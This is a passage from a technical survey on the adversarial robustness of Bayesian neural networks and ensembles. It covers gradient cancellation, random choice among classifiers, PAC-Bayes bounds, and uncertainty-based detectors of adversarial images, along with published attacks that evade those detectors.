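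Other kernels that satisfy the theorem's conditions allow the exact mean to flip as well. Take the kernel 1/(1 + |x − x′|²) and three training points without noise, with output 1 at x₁ = 0 and output −1 at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Above the middle point, the posterior mean is

m(0, x₂) = 3.14/(1 + x₂²) − 4.29/(2 + x₂²)

On the line this equals 1, and by symmetry the gradient is zero in every direction. But the mean turns negative once x₂ exceeds 1.32, because the influence of the middle point fades faster than that of its neighbours. A gradient-based attack can find this sign change if it starts slightly off the line, as PGD commonly does by starting from a random point near the input. At x₂ = 0.1 the slope is already −0.40.

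Neural networks can change in a similar way. Consider a rectified linear unit that outputs max(0, 1 + w·x₂), where w is +5 in one draw and −5 in another. From x₂ = 0 to 0.2, the two slopes cancel and the average output stays at 1. Beyond 0.2, the unit with w = −5 outputs 0, so its slope no longer offsets the other and the average rises. At x₂ = 1 the outputs are 6 and 0, which average to 3.

Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images in the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. A BNN sampled with HMC lost accuracy, while the most probable single network was very robust. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected the two about equally. To reduce this loss, they used a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions in which the data hardly vary. This makes the individual slopes small, so the model depends less on their cancelling.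 The prior raised a convolutional BNN's accuracy on noisy MNIST digits from 32.7% to 58.3%.

### Attacks along the data, and data that are not flat

The theorem does not restrict the gradient along the subspace. In the example with three training points, moving the input along the line flips the mean at a distance of 0.55, less than half the perpendicular distance.

Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the gradient along the data manifold also vanishes if the model has zero loss everywhere on that manifold, a condition no test set can confirm. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres lay on the data manifold, so cancelling the gradient components perpendicular to it would not have removed them.

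Melamed and colleagues also projected MNIST images onto a 32-dimensional subspace and attacked networks separately within it and perpendicular to it. Smaller initial weights increased the distance needed for a perpendicular attack, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

Real images lie only roughly on a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 95% of the variance is captured by 153 of 784 dimensions in MNIST and 216 of 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% breaks the theorem's premise, and it may help to tell the classes apart. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) points out that if the classes cannot be separated along the data manifold, the best classifier depends on the directions off it. For example, if one class lies at x₂ = 0.01 and the other at x₂ = −0.01, with the same values of x₁, an accurate classifier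 must respond to x₂. Averaging cannot remove its slope in that direction without making it inaccurate.

The premise holds exactly for some directions in MNIST, such as the corner pixels, which are always black. For a fully connected BNN, the average gradient with respect to those pixels is therefore zero on ordinary digits.

On curved data, the proof fails at step 4, because a direction perpendicular to the surface at x is generally not perpendicular to the line from x to a distant training point. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately, since under many kernels only nearby training points affect the prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales. This is plausible where the training points are dense. On the two concentric spheres, however, even the nearest training points are usually too far apart for the surface between them to be nearly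 flat. Cancellation would not be enough for robustness there anyway, because a correct model must change its answer within the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

### Measurements on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on a regression task with two inputs and all the data on the line x₁ = x₂. They trained networks with one hidden layer, using either HMC or ordinary training, and measured the slope perpendicular to the line at 70 points along it. For HMC, they averaged the slope over the draws. The table gives the mean over the 70 points. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the observation noise that the model assumes.

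| Method | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, σ = 0.4 | 0.0556 | 0.0613 | 0.0132 |
| HMC, σ = 0.25 | 0.0976 | 0.0702 | 0.0359 |
| HMC, σ = 0.1 | 0.1127 | 0.0539 | 0.0479 |
| Ordinary training | 0.4337 | 0.2612 | 0.1234 |

With 512 neurons and σ = 0.4, the average perpendicular gradient for HMC was 0.0132, about a ninth of the 0.1234 for ordinary training. This was the largest reduction among the three noise levels. At σ = 0.1, the gradient was still more than a third of the value for ordinary training. Bortolussi and colleagues report that the gradient falls as networks widen, but at σ = 0.4 the average rose slightly between 16 and 64 neurons, while the largest value among the 70 points fell.

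The trend with width is weak evidence for the infinite-width theorem. Under the symmetric Gaussian prior that the theorem assumes, the exact posterior average of the input gradient would be zero at all three widths, so the remaining gradient probably reflects imperfect sampling. The experiment also compares an average of many networks with single networks. A fairer test of whether the Bayesian posterior itself matters would have used as a baseline either an average of several ordinarily trained networks or a single network trained with a penalty on large weights.

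Along the line, the gradients were much larger and differed less between the methods. With 512 neurons, they averaged 1.20 for HMC at σ = 0.4 and 1.53 for ordinary training. The networks needed some slope in that direction because the function they had to learn varies along the line. The HMC network's slope along the line was about 90 times its perpendicular slope, so an attacker could still change the prediction by moving the input along the line. The same researchers report that BNNs trained on images resisted several attacks, but Feng and colleagues later successfully attacked even HMC-trained networks.

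## When an averaged prediction is more robust than a single network

Cancelling gradients protect an averaged prediction only in directions that the data do not constrain. In other directions, the average can be more robust than a single sampled network if the sampled networks have different weaknesses. Networks drawn from the prior are the simplest case to start with, because they are independent and several theorems describe how easy each one is to attack.

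### One draw from the prior

Suppose a linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of f(x) = w·x. Its d weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

1. The output at a given input x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.
2. The gradient is w itself, and its length is close to s√d.
3. The shortest move that flips the sign follows the gradient and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, which is typically about ‖x‖/√d.

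The scale s cancels. With 784 pixels, ‖x‖/√d is 3.6% of the input's length ‖x‖. Half of all such functions change sign within a distance of 2.4% of ‖x‖, and 95% within 7%. Limiting the change to each pixel doesn't help much. If an image's root-mean-square brightness is 0.5, the median change needed to flip the sign is 0.015 per pixel, a twentieth of the usual limit for MNIST.

Unlike the concentration theorems, which show that a fixed classifier is vulnerable on most inputs, this calculation applies to any given input, such as a particular photograph, and shows that most random classifiers are vulnerable there.

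Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deep networks with random Gaussian weights. They proved that the gradient barely changes within a ball around the input, so the network is almost linear there. They also proved that the ball is large enough for a step along the gradient to change the sign of the output, as before. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, and no layer may be exponentially wider than another. Some limit on depth is necessary because, as they also proved, a random ReLU network can be deep enough to compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

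*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width. Its proof requires the network to be almost linear only along the gradient, not throughout a ball. The result also covers Gaussian processes, so making a BNN infinitely wide does not make draws from its prior robust.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) returns to concentration of measure. One of its theorems assumes that every activation function is odd, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. An input can be rotated by applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position. Among all the rotated copies, half have a positive output and half a negative one, and by concentration of measure almost every copy is close to one with the opposite sign.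 Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, which leaves their distribution unchanged. The original input is therefore as likely as a randomly rotated copy to be close to an input with the opposite sign.

This theorem allows any width and depth, and a second theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth, but the constants are loose. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs, the formula for odd activations guarantees a 50% probability of a sign change only within a distance of 24% of the input's length, ten times the median distance for a linear function. For convolutional networks, the bound depends on the number of channels at each position, and a colour photograph's three channels are too few for the bound to be useful.

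Daniely's proof does not show how to find the adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, for smooth activation functions, a single gradient step changes the sign of the network's output with at least 95% probability. For typical inputs, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of input values. This is essentially the shortest possible distance, since even a random linear function rarely changes sign much closer to the input. The proof still requires the input to have more channels than a photograph has.

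Averaging draws from the prior does not improve robustness. The average of n random networks with one hidden layer is a random network with n times as many hidden units, apart from a constant factor that leaves the sign unchanged, so Montanari and Wu's theorem also applies to the average. In the linear case, averaging shrinks the gradient by a factor of √n, but it shrinks the output by the same factor because the draws' outputs have random signs. For averaging to help, the data must make the draws agree on the label while leaving their gradients different.

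### What averaging guarantees

For posterior draws, there is a simple guarantee in terms of the usual logarithmic loss.

1. At any allowed input, the loss of the averaged probability is at most the average of the draws' losses, because the negative logarithm is convex.
2. Each draw's loss there is at most that draw's own worst-case loss.
3. The loss of the average is therefore at most the average of the draws' worst-case losses. This holds at every allowed input, including the worst one for the average.

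In symbols:

max loss of the average ≤ (1/n) Σ max loss of draw i

The attacker can choose a different input for each draw on the right side, but must use the same input against all draws on the left. The table shows this for two draws and an attacker who can make one of two changes, A or B.

| Situation | P(true label), draw 1, under A / B | P(true label), draw 2, under A / B | Average under A / B | Worst-case loss of the average | Average of the draws' worst-case losses |
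|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different weaknesses | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| Same weakness | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| One robust draw | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.475 / 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.55 |

If the weaknesses differ, the average is robust although an attacker can fool either draw. If the draws share a weakness, averaging gains nothing.

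The last row shows that the average can be worse than the best draw. Draw 1 resists both changes, but its average with draw 2 is wrong under change A. The guarantee compares the average only with the draws' mean performance. It does not cover a trained point estimate, which need not resemble a typical draw. For example, when data lie on a linear subspace, a network with the most probable weights does not respond to changes perpendicular to that subspace, while individual draws do.

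The guarantee doesn't carry over to accuracy either, because one confidently wrong draw can outweigh several that are barely right.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an example in which averaging two classifiers does worse than using either one alone, even without an attack. The two linear classifiers have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the correct output is positive at both (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). At each point one classifier outputs 1 and the other −3. Each classifier is therefore right at one point, but the averaged output is −1 at both, which is wrong. Converting the outputs to probabilities before averaging still gives the wrong answer at both points.

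A weaker statement about accuracy does follow. The loss on any misclassified input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the average is therefore at most the draws' average worst-case loss divided by 0.69. If that loss is 0.07, the share is at most about 10%. If it is 0.69 or more, the bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out, so the bound is useful only when the draws are already fairly robust.

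### How correlated gradients limit the gain

In the linear case, the gain from averaging depends on the angles between the draws' gradients. Suppose n draws all give the output m at some input, their gradients all have length g, and the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is ρ. The squared length of the average gradient is then

‖average gradient‖² = (1/n²) · (n·g² + n(n − 1)·ρg²) = g² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

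In the squared length of the summed gradient, the n draws contribute g² each and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρg² each. Averaging therefore leaves the output at m but multiplies the gradient's length by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), and the distance to a sign change grows by the inverse of that factor.

| Cosine ρ | 5 draws | 25 draws | 100 draws | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 10.0 times | no limit |
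| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Averaging 100 draws increases the distance tenfold if their gradients are uncorrelated. If the cosine between gradients is 0.25, 100 draws only about double the distance, and five draws already increase it by a factor of 1.6. The gain is smaller because averaging does not remove the component that all the gradients share.

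The cosine between the draws' gradients cannot stay at exactly zero for an unlimited number of draws. If all the draws give the same positive output at x, their gradients must all have a positive component along x. Suppose the gradients have nothing else in common, and each draw alone changes sign at the typical distance of ‖x‖/√d. The cosine is then 1/d, or 1/784 for an MNIST image. Averaging can increase the distance by a factor of at most √784 = 28, at which point the attacker has to shrink the image to zero.

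Trained classifiers share more than this, because an accurate classifier has to respond to whatever separates the classes. Szegedy and colleagues found that one perturbation can fool separately trained networks, which also suggests a substantial common component. It is uncertain how far the linear formula applies to trained networks, because Bartlett and colleagues proved near-linearity only for random weights and left open whether it survives training.

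### Choosing one draw at random

Instead of averaging, a system can pick one draw at random for each query and use its label. The attacker knows all the draws and their probabilities but not which one the system will pick. At a given input, the attacker's chance of success is the largest share of draws that a single allowed change can fool.

Suppose change A fools only draw 1 and change B fools only draw 2. The attacker always wins if the system always uses the same draw, but wins half the time if the system picks between the two draws by coin flip, as in matching pennies.

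Averaging the same two draws can do better or worse than the coin. If the fooled draw gives the true label a probability of 0.20 and the other gives it 0.90, the average is 0.55, so the averaged prediction is correct under both changes. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.60 instead, the average is 0.305 and the attacker always wins.

Choosing a network at random has no such advantage when there is no attacker. The error rate is the average of the networks' error rates, so the best single network does at least as well. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that minimising ordinary error requires no randomisation.

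Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a coin flip between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their robust errors, the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one. Let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. The coin flip has a robust error of

(η₁ + η₂ − q) / 2

and this is lower than both η₁ and η₂ only if q exceeds the difference between them. If the robust errors are 50% and 54%, q must be above 4%. With q = 10%, the coin flip brings the robust error down to 47%. They also proved that no weighted coin does better than both the fair coin and the better classifier used alone.

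For M classifiers with robust errors in ascending order, η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M, they proved that any random choice has a robust error between

the smallest value of η_k / k and η_M

The upper limit means that random choice is never worse than the worst member. Averaging lacks this guarantee, as their example with two linear classifiers shows. The lower limit applies when the members share no weaknesses. For five classifiers with robust errors of 58% each, the limits are 11.6% and 58%. Actual networks stay near the top of this range. When Dbouk and Shanbhag chose at random among five networks, each with a robust error of about 58% on CIFAR-10, the robust error was still 54%.

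*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) generalised the calculation to any distribution over classifiers, including a posterior over weights. The robust error of random choice equals the average robust error of the draws minus the "matching penny gap". At each input, this gap is the share of draws that an attacker can fool individually, minus the largest share that the attacker can fool with a single change to the input.

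In one of their examples, the gap reaches 100%. The posterior contains linear classifiers in every direction, and the distance from the only data point to each boundary is exactly the largest change the attacker can make. The attacker can fool any one classifier, but never two with the same change, so choosing a classifier at random is perfectly robust. In high dimensions, the boundaries do not have to be exactly at this limit, because random directions are almost perpendicular to each other. With 784 input dimensions, an attacker would need about 22 times the original limit to fool 10% of the classifiers at once. If the classifiers' directions were correlated, a much smaller increase would be enough.

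### Replacing random choice with a fixed rule

With two classes, some fixed classifier always has robust error at least as low as a given random classifier's. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier predicts class 1 at x. We get the same probabilities if we pick a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and predict class 1 whenever h(x) exceeds t. Each threshold defines a fixed classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the random classifier's robust error is at least the average of these fixed classifiers' robust errors over all thresholds. At least one of them has robust error no higher than that average, and so no higher than the random classifier's.

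For a BNN, each fixed rule is a vote that predicts class 1 if more than a fraction t of the draws do. The theorem doesn't show that the best threshold is one half, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary majority vote matches picking a draw at random. It also doesn't directly apply to averaged probabilities, which depend on how confident each draw is.

The fixed rule may be more complex than any of the draws. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe four data points for which no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/3. A coin flip between two of the best linear classifiers reaches 1/4. Thresholding that coin flip gives two fixed rules. One predicts "class 1" when at least one of the classifiers does, and the other only when both do. At least one of these rules must have a robust error of 1/4 or less, but neither need be linear.

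This partly explains an apparent conflict with *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), which proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better. The attacker in that paper incurs a small penalty for each change, and so leaves an input unchanged if no allowed change can push it across the boundary. The defender can then improve by relabelling the strip next to the boundary, after which the attacker has a new best response. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' theorem concerns an attacker who faces no such penalty.

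With three or more classes, a fixed classifier cannot always be as robust as one that chooses labels at random. Suppose three equally likely images have the labels 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker can move any two of them to a common midpoint, but not all three to one point. A fixed classifier gives one label at each midpoint, so it misclassifies at least one of the two images moved there. No single image belongs to all three pairs, so at least two of the three images are vulnerable and the robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that picks one of the two possible labels at random at each midpoint has a robust error of 1/2.

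An averaged prediction is a fixed classifier, so no posterior can bring its robust error below 2/3 on these images. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to analyse discrete data of this kind and conclude that randomisation can be crucial when there are more than two classes.

However, choosing a network at random for each prediction is a poor defence if the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. Averaging predictions over a fixed set of stored draws gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a failed attack will fail again if repeated.

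Random choice can also come with a guarantee if a small change to the input hardly alters the probabilities of the answers. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that if no allowed change moves the distribution of answers by more than τ in total variation, the robust error exceeds the ordinary error by at most τ. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input ensures this for Euclidean changes of up to ε, with

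τ = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

If ε and σ are both 0.5, τ is 38%. The system's designer adds this noise and can set its level. Sampling weights from a posterior gives no comparable control, because the draws may agree closely wherever data are plentiful.

### Bounds on robust error for new inputs

The results so far compare averages with draws but don't say how robust the draws will be on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") address this for a whole distribution over networks. Suppose P is a distribution fixed before seeing the N training examples, and Q is any distribution chosen afterwards. A standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

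average error of draws from Q ≤ their average training error + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P. The theorem works for any loss between 0 and 1. It therefore still holds if an error means that some allowed change to the example fools the draw. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) proves a bound of this type on the expected adversarial loss.

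With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, the square-root term adds 20 percentage points to the training error if the divergence is 5,000, and 65 points if it is 50,000. For a network with 100,000 weights, a divergence of 50,000 is only 0.5 per weight, so the bound is informative only if the posterior stays close to the prior.

This formula requires the true worst-case training error, so an error rate measured with PGD does not give a valid bound. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) avoids the search for the worst case by sampling perturbations at random. It bounds both the average error over these samples and the error under the worst of several samples. These quantities are easier to estimate, but they describe a weaker attacker. If one in 1,000 perturbations fools the model on some image, a single random perturbation succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of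 100 succeeds about 10% of the time, while an exhaustive search always succeeds.

Standard PAC-Bayes bounds also limit the average error of individual draws, not the error of the averaged prediction. For a majority vote the bound doubles, because the vote can be wrong only if at least half the draws are wrong. A 30% bound on the average error of the draws therefore becomes a 60% bound for the vote. For averaged probabilities even this factor of two is not guaranteed, because a small share of confidently wrong draws can make the average wrong.

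The bound allows Q to be any distribution, and the one with the lowest robust error need not be the ordinary Bayesian posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) compares the ordinary posterior with one that replaces the usual loss with the worst-case loss. It derives PAC-Bayes bounds for both, and in its experiments the modified posterior was consistently more robust.

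### Smoother priors

Reducing the variance of a prior does not make networks drawn from the prior itself more robust, even though it favours small weights and networks with small weights change slowly with their input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight in a layer halves the output everywhere, so the output changes sign at the same distance from the input. Bartlett and colleagues note that this is why the scale of the weights does not matter for their theorem.

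The variance matters once the data determine part of the function. Suppose a linear model has 101 inputs and is trained on 100 examples. In each example, the first input is 1 or −1, and the target equals that input plus noise of variance 1. The other 100 inputs are always zero, so their weights keep the prior's standard deviation. The table shows how far an attacker must move the test input (1, 0, …, 0) to change the sign of the output.

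| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of the first weight | Distance, typical draw | Distance, average of 25 draws | Distance, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1 |

Reducing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 makes a typical draw more than four times as robust, because it shrinks the 100 irrelevant weights more than the useful one. Reducing it further to 0.01 removes the gain because the prior then outweighs the data, and about one draw in six misclassifies the test input even without an attack.

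The exact average is equally robust under all three priors, because the irrelevant weights cancel. In practice, a BNN averages a limited number of draws, so the prior still affects its robustness. A prior that is narrow only for weights on inputs that hardly vary, like the one Izmailov and colleagues used against noise, would shrink the irrelevant weights but not the useful one.

In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found evidence that robustness is sensitive to the variance of the prior. They used independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and fitted the posteriors by variational inference. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how fast its output can change.

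## Using uncertainty to reject adversarial inputs

A BNN may still be safe to use if it abstains on the inputs it would get wrong, even if neither averaging nor a better prior keeps the predicted label correct. Abstaining when uncertainty exceeds a threshold achieves this only if the model's uncertainty is above the threshold on the misclassified inputs that an attacker chooses.

### Calibration under attack

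A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes 10,000 predictions at 99% confidence, about 100 are wrong. This error rate is an average over ordinary inputs. An attacker who can recognise the 100 errors can submit only those inputs, and the model will then be wrong every time at 99% confidence. If such an attacker supplies a tenth of the inputs that get this confidence, accuracy at that confidence falls to 0.9 × 99%, or about 89%.

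Under the strong assumption that the true labelling rule is a random draw from the prior, the exact Bayesian posterior predictive gives the correct probability of each label for any input, given the training data. This holds even if an attacker chooses the input after studying the model and the data, because that choice adds no information about the label.

Real attackers do have further information, since they can look at a photograph and see that it shows a panda. Real priors are also wrong, because they allow nearly identical photographs to have different labels. If a prior ruled this out, the posterior predictive would be the same for both photographs, so an adversarial example against an exact posterior predictive shows that the prior allowed the labels to differ.

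### How close the confident errors are

The concentration theorems also apply to the smaller set of errors that a model makes with enough confidence to answer. In the Gaussian case, if the model makes confident errors on 1% of ordinary inputs, half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of such an error. Cutting that rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, increases the distance an attacker has to move these inputs by only 60%, to 3.72.

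A stricter threshold also makes the model abstain more often, and an attacker can target the set of inputs it abstains on too. The table shows this for a hypothetical model with Gaussian inputs. The distances are upper limits for sets of any shape.

| Threshold | Abstains on | Confident errors | Half of inputs lie this close to an abstention | Half of inputs lie this close to a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
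| None | 0% | 1% | – | 2.33 |
| Moderate | 5% | 0.1% | 1.64 | 3.09 |
| Strict | 20% | 0.01% | 0.84 | 3.72 |

The measurements with half-spaces showed that image datasets are less concentrated than this, so the theorem does not rule out a good detector for photographs. Experiments are needed to tell whether any existing detector is good.

### Dropout as a detector

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples with dropout. Their detector runs a dropout network many times on the same input, adds up the variances of the predicted probabilities, and rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

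Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial examples made by two simple attacks, one of them FGSM, while rejecting fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It still caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the examples came from a stronger iterative attack that was not designed to evade it.

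They then attacked the network and the detector together. Their first attempt treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class for the attack to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs. Gradient descent could not balance the parts of the objective because the variance depends on predicted probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude.

Their next attempt did not use the variance. They sampled a number of dropout networks, held them fixed, and searched for a single change to the input that made all of them predict the same wrong label. If enough sampled networks agree, nearly all the others will too, and the variance stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The first attempt alone would have made the detector look far stronger than it was.

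The attack did need larger changes. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 5/255, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

They explain the increase by comparing the task of fooling every dropout network at once to making an example that transfers between separately trained networks, which is about as hard but can be done. On MNIST, an attacker using a different network, trained on different data, still succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with an average distance of 4.23.

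Feinman and colleagues also proposed a density-based detector, which rejects an image whose features in the network's last hidden layer lie far from those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial images got a higher density score than their originals. The hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the data manifold therefore fails, at least in that feature space.

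MNIST can make adversarial inputs look easier to detect than they are. Natural digits have black borders, and typical attacks brighten the border pixels slightly, so even a simple statistical test can tell attacked digits from natural ones. An attacker can avoid this by leaving those pixels unchanged.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes avoid the crude approximation that dropout makes, but their uncertainty responds slowly to small changes. Take an RBF kernel with prior standard deviation 1 and length scale ℓ, the distance over which outputs stay strongly correlated. Moving the input by a distance δ changes the posterior standard deviation by at most

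√(2(1 − exp(−δ²/2ℓ²)))

because the outputs at the two points cannot differ by more than this, in standard deviation, even before any data arrive. For a move of a tenth of the length scale, the limit is 0.10. An input that starts in a region of low uncertainty therefore stays in one. The predicted mean can still cross the class boundary over the same distance if training points of different classes lie close together.

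This gap helps to explain how Grosse and colleagues' attack on Gaussian process classifiers could produce confident errors without raising uncertainty.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a defense that detects attacks up to a given size can be turned into one that correctly classifies attacks up to half that size. Researchers had often assumed that detection was much easier than correct classification.

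Here a detector is any classifier that may abstain, such as a BNN with an uncertainty threshold. It is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, at every point within ε of x, either gives the correct label or abstains. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never abstains. Given a possibly altered input z, the classifier does the following:

- If the detector answers at z, copy its label.
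- If the detector abstains at z, search for a point within ε/2 of z where it answers, and copy that label.
- If there is no such point, guess.

The classifier is correct at every point within ε/2 of x:

1. Suppose an attacker moves x to a point z at most ε/2 away. If the detector answers at z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x.
2. If the detector abstains at z, the search cannot come up empty. The original x is within ε/2 of z, and the detector answers there.
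3. The search may find some other point z′ instead of x. But z′ is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so z′ is within ε of x.
4. The detector answers at z′, and every answer it gives within ε of x is correct. The classifier therefore copies the correct label.

The share of inputs on which the classifier is robust up to ε/2 is at least the share on which the detector is robust up to ε. The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

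Searching for an input that the detector accepts can be intractable for a neural network, so the classifier may be far too slow to use. However, the classifier needs no additional training data, because it only queries an already trained detector.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust on x up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust on x up to ε. The detector abstains whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of the input, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Suppose it returned a wrong label at a point z within ε of x. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of z, including the midpoint between x and z. This is a contradiction, because the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is correct. The detector is less accurate than the classifier on unaltered inputs, because it abstains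 on some that are near a class boundary.

Any limit on the robustness of all classifiers therefore also applies to all abstaining models at twice the distance. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and a detector answers at least 60% of unaltered images correctly, the classifier built from it assigns no single label to more than half of the images. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues then implies that this classifier can be robust to changes of size 2L on at most 17% of images, so the detector can be robust to changes of size 4L on at most 17%. The result of Bubeck and colleagues about tasks that take exponential time does not carry over to abstaining models, because the classifier built from the detector may itself take exponential time.

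### Checking published detectors

Tramèr also used the theorem to check claims about 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the reported rates of ordinary errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100% to get the robust accuracy that the results implied. He then compared this figure with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. The table gives some of the results, including one for Feinman and colleagues. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

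| Dataset and limit for the detector | Robust accuracy implied for the detector, at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.7 (Feinman and colleagues) | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |
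| ImageNet, 2/255 per pixel | 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr attributes this mainly to weak testing, because most authors had tried only fixed attacks that did not account for the detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors.

This check cannot prove that a claim is false, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because lack of data seems to limit current robust classifiers more than lack of computation. Results with proofs of robustness support him. On CIFAR-10, one detector has a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% proven for a classifier at 4/255.

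### When the attacker wants a refusal

The definition used in this theorem counts every abstention on an altered input as a success for the defender. That suits a system that can easily fall back on something else, such as a person who reviews the rejected inputs, but not a system that has to keep working, because an attacker may want valid inputs refused.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector catches 96% of attacks while rejecting 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 96 adversarial ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Anyone who reviews the alarms will soon expect the next one to be false, and an attacker can trigger more at will.

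Attacks can also target a model's confidence and leave its predicted labels unchanged, an approach that Galil and El-Yaniv formulated. Suppose a model classifies 90 images correctly with a confidence of 0.95 and ten incorrectly with a confidence of 0.60. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.80, it answers only the 90. An attacker then alters every image slightly, which lowers the confidence to 0.70 on the 90 and raises it to 0.90 on the ten. Accuracy over all 100 images is still 90%, so a standard test of robust accuracy would show no damage, but the model now answers only the ten images it gets wrong.

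### Training a model to abstain

Adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked images, improves robust accuracy. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether it also improves abstention. Their study is one of the more carefully controlled on this question because they compared six versions of adversarial training using the same architectures, training budgets and attacks, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

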